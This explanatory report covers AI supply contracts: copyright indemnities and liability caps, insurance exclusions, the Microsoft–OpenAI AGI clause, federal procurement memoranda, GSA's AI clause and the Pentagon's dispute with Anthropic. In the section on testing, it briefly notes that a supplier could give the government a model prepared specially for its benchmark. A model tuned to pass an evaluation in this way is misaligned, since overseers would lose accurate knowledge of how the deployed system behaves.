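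The products and conditions differ across OpenAI's *Service terms*, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* and a product list from Google Cloud (2026). Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces some of Google's exclusions.

| Company | What the indemnity covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilots, GitHub Copilot and Azure OpenAI | Filters on where the customer controls them; on Azure OpenAI, also an instruction against infringement and a test report |
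| Google | Paid use of released versions of Gemini, Imagen, Veo and some other products | Filters and similar tools left on; no use after notice of an infringement claim; no trademark claims |
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare | Filters and citations used; no altered output; no infringement the customer should have known about |
| Anthropic | Paid use under its commercial terms | Use within the terms; no claims arising from the customer's changes or inputs; no infringement the customer should have known about |

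This protection depends on which product a customer uses. OpenAI's output indemnity does not mention ChatGPT Business, so a small firm on that plan appears to have no protection. OpenAI also excludes beta products and Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices. Google gives no indemnity for products it has not fully released, according to terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*. Google's April 2026 list of covered models includes only its own, so a business that runs Claude on Google's cloud would have to rely on Anthropic for indemnity.

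Microsoft sets a similar limit in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants. SAMexpert reports that customers who connect an outside model lose cover for its output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the conditions there. In 2026, Microsoft also deleted a paragraph about the copyright commitment from its terms without mentioning the deletion in its description of the changes. The cover continued, but a customer reading only the new terms might not have realised that.

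OpenAI has less freedom to weaken its indemnity than to rewrite its usage policies. Under the May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI may not materially reduce the indemnity's protection without the customer's written consent. Microsoft can add conditions to its own indemnity, but it generally gives customers six months to meet them.

### How the conditions steer deployers

A software company that builds a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI must meet several conditions to keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims. It must include a standing instruction that tells the model not to infringe copyright. It must also test the assistant for copied text, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report of the results. Microsoft also requires a filter that blocks known protected text and another that blocks "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's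 safeguards.

A coding assistant can use a looser setting that labels matching code instead of blocking it. The customer must then follow any licence the label cites. If a copyright owner sues, the customer has to show Microsoft that it met all the relevant conditions.

These conditions resemble regulation, except that the penalty for ignoring them is losing a benefit. Microsoft doesn't need to inspect anyone, since a deployer that ignores the conditions risks having to pay a judgment without Microsoft's help. But a careless company could run its assistant for years before anyone asked for the test report. The incentive is also weak for a business that uses a model to sort its internal email, because copyright owners are unlikely to see the output.

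Under Google's notice condition, a customer who keeps using a piece of output after a copyright owner complains about it loses the indemnity for that use. A cautious customer will probably remove the material even if the complaint is weak, which gives copyright owners some power without going to court.

Customers who carefully review and edit a model's output can lose indemnity protection. Developers tell customers to review what a model writes, and a good editor will usually change something. Anthropic withdraws its indemnity only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes. OpenAI's exclusion has no such limit and applies where the customer modified the output or combined it with products OpenAI did not supply. Most companies that buy access to OpenAI's API combine the model with their own product, so a literal reading would remove much of the protection. An arbitrator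 might well read the clause more narrowly, but customers cannot count on that.

Anthropic's indemnity also strengthens its Usage Policy, because the indemnity covers only use that complies with Anthropic's terms, which include the policy. A deployer that breaks the policy may keep its account for years if Anthropic doesn't notice, but have no indemnity when a copyright owner sues.

The developer normally controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers and arguments. It may care more about setting a precedent on AI training than about ending one customer's case quickly. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer can reject a settlement that would make the customer admit wrongdoing or accept continuing obligations. OpenAI can respond to a likely infringement claim by replacing the service or, if other solutions are impractical, by ending the contract and refunding prepaid fees. That protects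 the customer from the claim but could leave its product without a model.

### The scale of the copyright risk

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action brought by authors. Judge Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that Anthropic could be liable for downloading pirated copies to build a library.

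The authors sued Anthropic for its own copying, so this was not an indemnity claim. The settlement also left open claims about what Claude writes, which customers are more likely to face. But it shows how quickly copyright damages add up when one company has copied many works, and few customers could pay even a small fraction of the settlement amount. An indemnity therefore protects a customer only to the extent that the developer can pay. Large customers should care about this because a serious flaw in a model could produce claims against many customers at once.

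### Liability caps and disclaimers

Developers accept far less responsibility for wrong answers. Anthropic and OpenAI supply their services "as is". Anthropic disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate and requires business customers to warn their users to check factual statements independently. In its services agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but not that outputs will be accurate. Under Google's Workspace terms, as Synthedia quotes them, generated output is not designed to meet a customer's legal or regulatory obligations.

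OpenAI's 2025 agreement caps liability at 12 months' payments, much as Anthropic's standard terms do. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, or the customer's duty to pay its bills. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from OpenAI's business terms dated January 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap*, Google also caps liability for its Gemini API at 12 months' payments, but may choose to supply the service again instead.

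Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side can usually recover lost profits or other indirect losses, but a customer can if OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties. For example, a manufacturer whose designs leaked through such a breach could claim for lost sales. The customer can still recover no more than the annual cap of one year's fees, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

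TermScout, which rates contracts, reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. The copyright indemnities from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore not typical of the market. ConductAtlas finds clauses similar to OpenAI's on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, but its category is very loose and includes a notice from the retailer Target to shoppers in New Jersey.

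Customers also indemnify developers. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they put into Claude, as well as claims related to breaches of the Usage Policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement goes further by requiring customers to cover any claim related to an application they build, even if they broke no rule. If a patient sued OpenAI over bad advice from a clinic's chatbot, the clinic could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages.

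This duty could become more expensive as customers let models act for them. OpenAI's current terms make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Google Cloud extended its usage restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

### A $2 million loss

Suppose a customs consultancy pays a developer $60,000 a year for an AI model, under terms that cap liability at 12 months' fees but exempt indemnities from the cap. The consultancy uses the model to write a published guide to import rules, and a publisher wins $2 million because the guide contains copied passages. If the consultancy met all the indemnity's conditions, the developer pays the full $2 million, about 33 times the annual fee. If the consultancy had switched off a required filter, it would probably have to pay the award itself.

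Suppose instead that the guide was fine, but the model understated the duty on a client's imports. The consultancy passed on the figure, and the client won $2 million from the consultancy over the error. The copyright indemnity does not apply, so the most the consultancy can normally recover from the developer is $60,000, or 3% of its loss. It will more likely recover nothing, because it must first prove that the developer broke the contract, and the developer never promised a correct answer.

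| Cause of the $2 million loss | Developer pays | Consultancy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim, conditions met | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Copyright claim, required filter off | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Wrong answer, breach of contract proved | At most $60,000 | At least $1,940,000 |
| Wrong answer, no breach | $0 | $2,000,000 |

This contract therefore gives the developer a strong financial reason to stop its models from copying and a much weaker one to stop them from being wrong. One argument for this split is that the consultancy can look up a customs duty but can't search the training data for the source of a paragraph. Another is that a developer that accepted unlimited liability for every use of its model would have to charge much more than $60,000. The first argument is weaker when the customer can't check the answer either, as when it uses a model to translate into a language that none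 of its staff can read.

### Insurers add exclusions

A consultancy would normally rely on its professional liability insurance for losses the developer doesn't cover. Some insurers have become reluctant to take on this risk. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that would remove coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

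Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Personal and advertising injury can include copyright infringement in an advertisement. The exclusions could matter to a company whose chatbot gives dangerous instructions for using a machine, but they would not affect the consultancy's claim over the wrong duty, which general liability insurance seldom covers.

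Because the exclusions are optional, two businesses with the same AI contract can have very different protection. Businesses can also buy specialist cover from Armilla, which began selling insurance against the failures of AI tools in 2025, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. An insurer selling such a policy has good reason to ask how the customer tests the model and who checks its answers. If this market grows, insurers could set rules for deployers on accuracy, much as Microsoft's indemnity sets rules on copyright.

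### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the strongest known private contract over an AI developer. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause through the companies' public statements.

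The clause was both a commercial term and a safeguard for OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's charter committed it to making AGI benefit all of humanity, and the clause would have kept its largest investor from controlling the commercial use of the most powerful systems. But the clause needed a workable definition of AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 2019 contract described AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That wording leaves much open to dispute, for example how to count occupations and what "most" means.

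A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, a total of about $100 billion. This test was easier to measure, but it had little to do with whether a system was dangerous or could outperform people. It also protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate those profits.

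#### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own judgment. The announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see.

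According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's exclusive rights, the requirement that OpenAI's API run only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft would all last until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would continue through 2032, even after AGI, so a declaration of AGI would already have much less effect than it originally would have.

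The agreement also affected what each company could build and sell. OpenAI could release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, and could offer API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft could pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Few private contracts restrict so directly how powerful a model may be, though OpenAI described the limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

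Much of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes from money. After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of its for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

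#### The end of the AGI clause

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft stated at the time that their agreement had not changed, and OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Directions on Microsoft (2026) recounts that Microsoft hinted it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business but did not sue.

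Two months later the companies amended the agreement. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the share remains 20%, up to an undisclosed total.

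Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. That is the natural reading for revenue and exclusivity, the two main terms that still depended on AGI. But the April announcement does not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to confidential research, so a small part of the 2025 arrangement may survive.

OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause. It probably mattered more in negotiations, because Microsoft had reason to make concessions in exchange for certainty about how long its rights would last. The clause also shows a weakness of private contracts as safeguards. It was supposed to protect humanity's interest in AGI, but Microsoft and OpenAI could drop it without consulting anyone else once a different deal suited them both.

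### What confidentiality hides

Some of what the public knows about the Microsoft agreement comes from leaks and a lawsuit. The Information obtained documents that revealed the $100 billion test, and the 2019 contract became public seven years after signing, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The size of the current cap on revenue sharing is still secret.

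Ordinary business deals attract less attention. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement bars both sides from speaking publicly about the agreement or their relationship without written permission. So a customer that negotiated a higher liability cap or an exception to the usage policy could not normally tell anyone, including other customers who might want the same terms. Customers can request OpenAI's security audit reports once a year, but these are also confidential.

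Published terms show what a customer gets without negotiating. A bank that spends $50 million a year may have negotiated stronger promises on accuracy, or it may have accepted the standard terms for a lower price. Outsiders can't tell which is more common, so they could easily underestimate how much large customers influence developers. They could also overestimate it by generalising from Microsoft, whose position as investor, supplier and customer is very unusual. Government contracts are somewhat easier to study because agencies publish many of their purchasing rules.

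Some potentially important contracts never take effect. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's models before abandoning it. Unlike an indemnity or a revenue share, that contract would have dealt directly with the models' safety.

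## What does the US government require of AI suppliers?

A federal agency can buy a chatbot largely on the developer's own terms or under a government clause that overrides them. Since October 19, 2026, new contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) awards for large language models must include a standard clause on data, testing and accuracy. GSA's first draft would also have stopped suppliers from refusing lawful government requests because of the suppliers' own policies, but GSA appears to have dropped that demand.

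### Four ways to buy AI

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases. Part 12 covers commercial products and services, meaning those a company also sells to the public. An agency that buys software this way generally accepts the seller's standard licence, except where it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs. The federal edition of Anthropic's terms fits this pattern, since it removed the customer's duty to indemnify Anthropic but kept the Usage Policy.

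Agencies make many commercial purchases by placing orders under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts whose prices and terms GSA has already negotiated. GSA had spent about a decade accommodating commercial software terms before it proposed its AI clause, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026).

An agency that needs a custom system can instead negotiate a contract under Part 15 of the FAR. It publishes its requirements and bargains with bidders over price and terms. Suppliers can ask for changes, but they start from the government's document rather than their own.

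Other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Congress lets certain agencies, including the Pentagon, use them for research and prototypes, and the two sides can negotiate almost all the terms, including limits on use. In 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements give a developer the most room to propose its own restrictions, though the agency can reject them.

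Under OneGov, which began in 2025, GSA negotiates with technology companies for the whole federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed that summer to offer agencies their chatbots for $1. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that, with an extended Anthropic deal close to its end in October 2026, GSA announced a 40% discount on usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase. OneGov mainly concerns price, and the underlying contract still determines whose terms prevail. A developer that charges $1 has almost no current revenue to lose, so the government's influence comes mostly from the prospect of later sales.

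### What the White House tells agencies to demand

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has issued three memoranda that shape federal AI contracts. The memoranda bind agencies, so a supplier has to comply with a requirement only once an agency writes it into a contract.

M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before an agency uses a model to help decide who receives disability payments, for example, it must test the system and assess its likely effects, and it must monitor the system once it is in use. The supplier has much of the information the agency needs to do this, so the agency has to ask for it in the contract.

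M-25-22 came out the same day and covers purchases. It tells agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. It also favours American AI and asks for contract terms that make it easier to switch suppliers, such as a right to export data. AI features embedded in common commercial products are exempt.

M-26-04, from December 2025, implements Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed that July. The order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately encode partisan judgments in a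 model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

To show compliance, a supplier must at least provide its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, such as training details, bias test results and descriptions of filters. Under the order, agencies are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A developer can therefore satisfy much of the memorandum with documents it already publishes.

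### Can a contract require a neutral model?

The executive order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but must not buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to ideological agendas. One example it gives is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. The government has a reasonable case as a buyer, because an agency that uses a model to summarise tax law needs accurate summaries. A private company could ask for the same from its supplier.

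"Ideological" is much harder to define in a contract than "accurate". A model that mentions racial disparities when asked about deaths in childbirth might seem thorough to one official and ideological to another. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know exactly what GSA meant by "unsolicited ideological content" and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked. The trade group Association for Competitive Technology (2026) objected that the principles could cover ordinary choices about training data. Every developer leaves some material out, and a critic can call almost any selection biased.

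The free-speech objection is stronger when a condition reaches beyond the work the government is funding. The Supreme Court gives the government broad freedom to decide what it pays for, but in 2013 it struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money for work on AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The rule reached beyond the funded work to what the groups professed as their own beliefs. By this reasoning, a requirement that applies only to a federal chatbot is easier to defend. But developers usually train one model for all their customers, so a federal rule about training could change the answers everyone gets.

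A developer could avoid this by giving the federal version a separate system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The contract's condition would then affect only the federal version. A developer could still quietly make its general model blander to protect its federal sales, and that would be very difficult to prove.

### The March draft

GSA published its first AI clause, 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by Baker Botts, describes the clause as turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

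GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". For example, Anthropic could not have relied on the ban in its Usage Policy to stop an agency from using Claude in a lawful facial recognition project.

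The draft rule required suppliers to remove their discretionary refusals, but it did not require them to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals learned in training could stay. Baker Botts concluded that the rule targeted filters, system prompts and restrictions on use. The firm also pointed out that removing refusals can conflict with the draft's demand for truthfulness, because some refusals are meant to stop a model from answering questions it can't answer reliably. The draft also required suppliers to notify the government when a change weakened the model's safety guardrails, which fits awkwardly with the requirement to remove refusals.

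The draft let the parties to an individual order revise the paragraph that contained both the licence and the ban on refusals. A developer with enough bargaining power could therefore have negotiated its restrictions back in, though it would have needed the agency's agreement for each order. The parties could not revise the paragraph on unbiased AI in the same way.

GSA released this draft through its process for updating the schedule, which allowed little time for comment. It had planned to add the clause to the schedule in late March or April. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed adding the clause and extended the comment period to April 3.

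### What changed by October

GSA published a second draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The notice invited comments until August 3 and left open whether GSA would next issue a formal rule or a class deviation. A class deviation lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts before it makes a formal rule. GSA chose to issue one at the end of September.

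| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems used in the contract | LLMs processing government data, with exemptions for incidental features and common products | LLMs that are a material feature of the purchase and handle government data |
| Use and refusals | Any lawful purpose; no refusals under discretionary policies | Narrower licence; ban on refusals apparently removed | No reported return of either term |
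| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Risk-based screening and a preference for US models | Foreign-control rules, with some exceptions for open models |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every provider | Four clauses for different roles | Applies to subcontractors doing AI work that involves government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Principles kept without that qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
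| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The June draft backed away from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It apparently dropped the ban on refusals too, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) compares the June and final versions in detail and reports no return of either term. The standard GSA clause therefore probably no longer contains an "any lawful use" requirement, although an agency can still seek one in a particular contract, as the Pentagon has done.

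The final clause overrides a supplier's own terms where they conflict with it. This includes terms that an employee accepts by clicking a button, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). For instance, a pop-up could not restore a supplier's right over government data that the clause had removed. But because the final clause omits the ban on refusals, a developer's list of forbidden uses conflicts with much less of it. Anthropic's ban on designing weapons should still apply to an ordinary GSA customer unless another part of the contract overrides it.

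#### Which products the clause covers

The March draft covered both the AI that the government bought and the AI that contractors used to perform their work. On a literal reading, a consultancy that used a chatbot to plan its staff's travel on a government project would have had to disclose the chatbot and make sure the chatbot's supplier followed the clause.

The June version covered only LLMs that processed government data. It exempted features "incidental" to the main purchase, a limit that Holland & Knight (2026) expected companies to test. Venable doubted in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) that the narrower title meant narrower control. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, still found the scope unclear and too far from commercial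 practice.

GSA's final clause applies to products in which an LLM is a "material feature". GSA named document and productivity tools, so an office suite with a prominent AI assistant is now more likely to be covered than it was in June. The clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, decides otherwise.

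#### Data and training

The March draft gave the government ownership of everything its users put into an AI system and nearly everything the system produced, including logs. Suppliers could not use this data to make business decisions or to train or improve any model, even one they sold only to other customers. For example, a developer that noticed agencies often asking for help with spreadsheets could not have used that information to plan its next product.

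Suppliers also had to follow "eyes off" procedures. Their staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each access. These restrictions would have made it harder for a developer to check whether an agency was breaking its usage policy.

Developers need some technical data to run a service, such as counts of how much text it processes. The drafts let them treat this data as their own unless it revealed "government usage context", but an essay in Lawfare pointed out that the June draft did not define the phrase. Even records that contain no text can be revealing. For example, if one office's requests for Farsi translation tripled overnight, the increase might hint at an operation.

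The final clause closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman proposed at GSA's July listening session. Protected context now means records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records count even if they do this only in combination. The clause also lets hosting and support companies access government data only as necessary for the contract.

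#### Foreign and open models

The March draft forbade foreign AI systems and any AI component that a non-US entity had developed or controlled, so one small foreign component could have disqualified an American product. In June GSA replaced the ban with risk-based screening. The trade association PSC (2026) welcomed the change but called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Such a developer may have posted its model online years ago and have no contract with the company now selling it to an agency.

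Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected that the clause could exclude open-source AI. An Nvidia executive argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted that view. Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data, so a developer that only posts its model online has none.

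GSA was stricter about where models come from. A contractor does not have to pass the foreign-control rules on to the makers of open-source components or "fully open" models, meaning those released with their training code and data as well as their weights. Models released with only their weights get no such exception. DeepSeek's R1, for example, can be downloaded freely, but DeepSeek has not released its training data. The rules would probably still apply to an American company that hosts R1 for an agency, even if no data reached China.

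#### Subcontractors and the 72-hour rule

In March GSA made the contractor responsible for every company behind its AI system. A reseller such as Carahsoft that supplied Claude would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance as well as its own. The June draft gave developers, operators, integrators and service providers separate flow-down clauses. The final clause removed those roles but still holds the main contractor responsible. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, collect written assurances from them and keep records of its checks.

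The contractor must also tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The March draft had set the same deadline for reporting confirmed or suspected security incidents, and required daily updates until the supplier resolved them. A reseller can meet these deadlines only if its own suppliers report problems quickly, so it has good reason to put a shorter deadline in its contracts with them.

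#### From "unbiased" to "reasonable efforts"

The March draft required only "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, but the June draft left out that qualifier. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for the results.

In the final clause, GSA dropped most uses of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Tillipman told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. She noted that GSA was limited in how much it could change while the executive order remained in force.

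Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that an administration could still interpret the duty broadly to pursue a political agenda, but that the shorter version left "less opportunity for political weaponization".

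A GSA spokesperson said the changes responded to feedback and would improve "commercial workability". GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir had asked it to withdraw the clause altogether, so the result is a compromise. The clause also received far more public scrutiny than Wisconsin's purchase of the COMPAS sentencing software.

### The right to test a model

An agency that approves one version of a model may soon be using another. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that, under the final clause, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side before replacing a model. The agency gets at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

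Developers may already meet this requirement. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told customers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended a newer model, giving them 61 days to switch. In a case like that, the clause adds little to what the supplier already does. A contractor that resells someone else's model has less control, and needs only to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor.

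The clause may matter more for changes that suppliers would rather not publicize. If a contractor finds that a material change has made a model less truthful, more biased or less well guarded, it has seven days to report the change. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so one that doesn't look for problems may have nothing to report.

The government can also run its own automated benchmarks on the system its employees use, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Otherwise, a supplier could offer a model prepared specially for the test. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal a benchmark only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against the supplier. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass the test, but it also makes it harder for them to contest a poor result before the government acts.

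For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and the sources the system retrieved. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and any model weights it fine-tuned for the agency, and document the deletion.

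### Where the clause stands

Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA issued it, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. They can also add it to existing contracts. Wiley reported that GSA intended to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6 through an update called Refresh 34. Companies already on the schedule normally have about 90 days to accept such a change, so even an update issued on time would not bind all of them before early 2027.

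The deviation remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. GSA has promised another round of public comment before adopting a rule, but in early October it had not announced any dates. It also does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of its changes. *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memorandum that sets out GSA's deviations, encourages readers to use AI tools to compare the old and new text.

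### Penalties for breaking the rules

The government can end a contract for its own convenience even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Termination for cause is more damaging because it puts a failure on the supplier's record and can make the supplier pay for removing the AI system. The final clause caps those costs at 25% of the affected order. If an agency ended a $400,000 order for cause and spent $150,000 on removing the system, the supplier would owe at most $100,000 of that.

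Suppliers may worry more about suspension. The June draft allowed an agency to suspend use of a model until the supplier dealt with performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time", without identifying a problem. An agency with several models available can do this with little disruption.

An agency can debar a company for serious misconduct, which generally bars it from new contracts across the federal government, often for up to three years. According to GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), contracting officers may also remove a supplier's products or terminate its contract if the supplier cannot reduce a supply chain risk, such as foreign control or weak cybersecurity.

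GSA has already excluded a leading developer. It took Anthropic off the schedule in early 2026 during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, months before the AI clause took effect. By October it was expanding its OneGov deal with Anthropic, so even a public exclusion can be temporary.

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from a company that knowingly cheats it. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Suppose a supplier promises not to train on an agency's data, trains on it anyway and bills the agency $200,000. If a court treated the whole amount as the loss, the supplier would owe $600,000 plus penalties. The supplier would argue that the agency received a working chatbot and lost much less.

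The Act also helps with breaches that an agency cannot see. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered, so an engineer who knows that a developer is training on agency chats has a financial reason to report it. Similar cases over cybersecurity have succeeded. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with security terms in federal contracts.

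A case about political bias would be much weaker. The government would have to show that the supplier knew it was not making "reasonable efforts", a phrase that leaves much room for honest disagreement, and that the failure mattered to the government's decision to pay. If an agency had found the bias in its own benchmarks and kept paying, the supplier would have a strong defence.

### Have the rules changed any models?

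OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their models for political bias since the executive order. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and Anthropic published a test of Claude's political even-handedness a month later. Such results would help a supplier answer questions under M-26-04. But the timing alone is weak evidence that the order caused this work, because both companies also sell to people across the political spectrum and had reason to do it without a federal customer.

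The technical terms of the GSA clause are more likely to produce visible changes. Suppliers must make best efforts to add an administrative audit trail and a way to run the government's benchmarks if their product lacks either. The clause lets them build some missing features after they win a contract, provided they offer an interim solution. Suppliers might then offer the same audit trail to banks and hospitals.

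## What happened when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on use?

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August, but a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld one of the sanctions.

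### Two limits that existed only on paper

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which government papers now call the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

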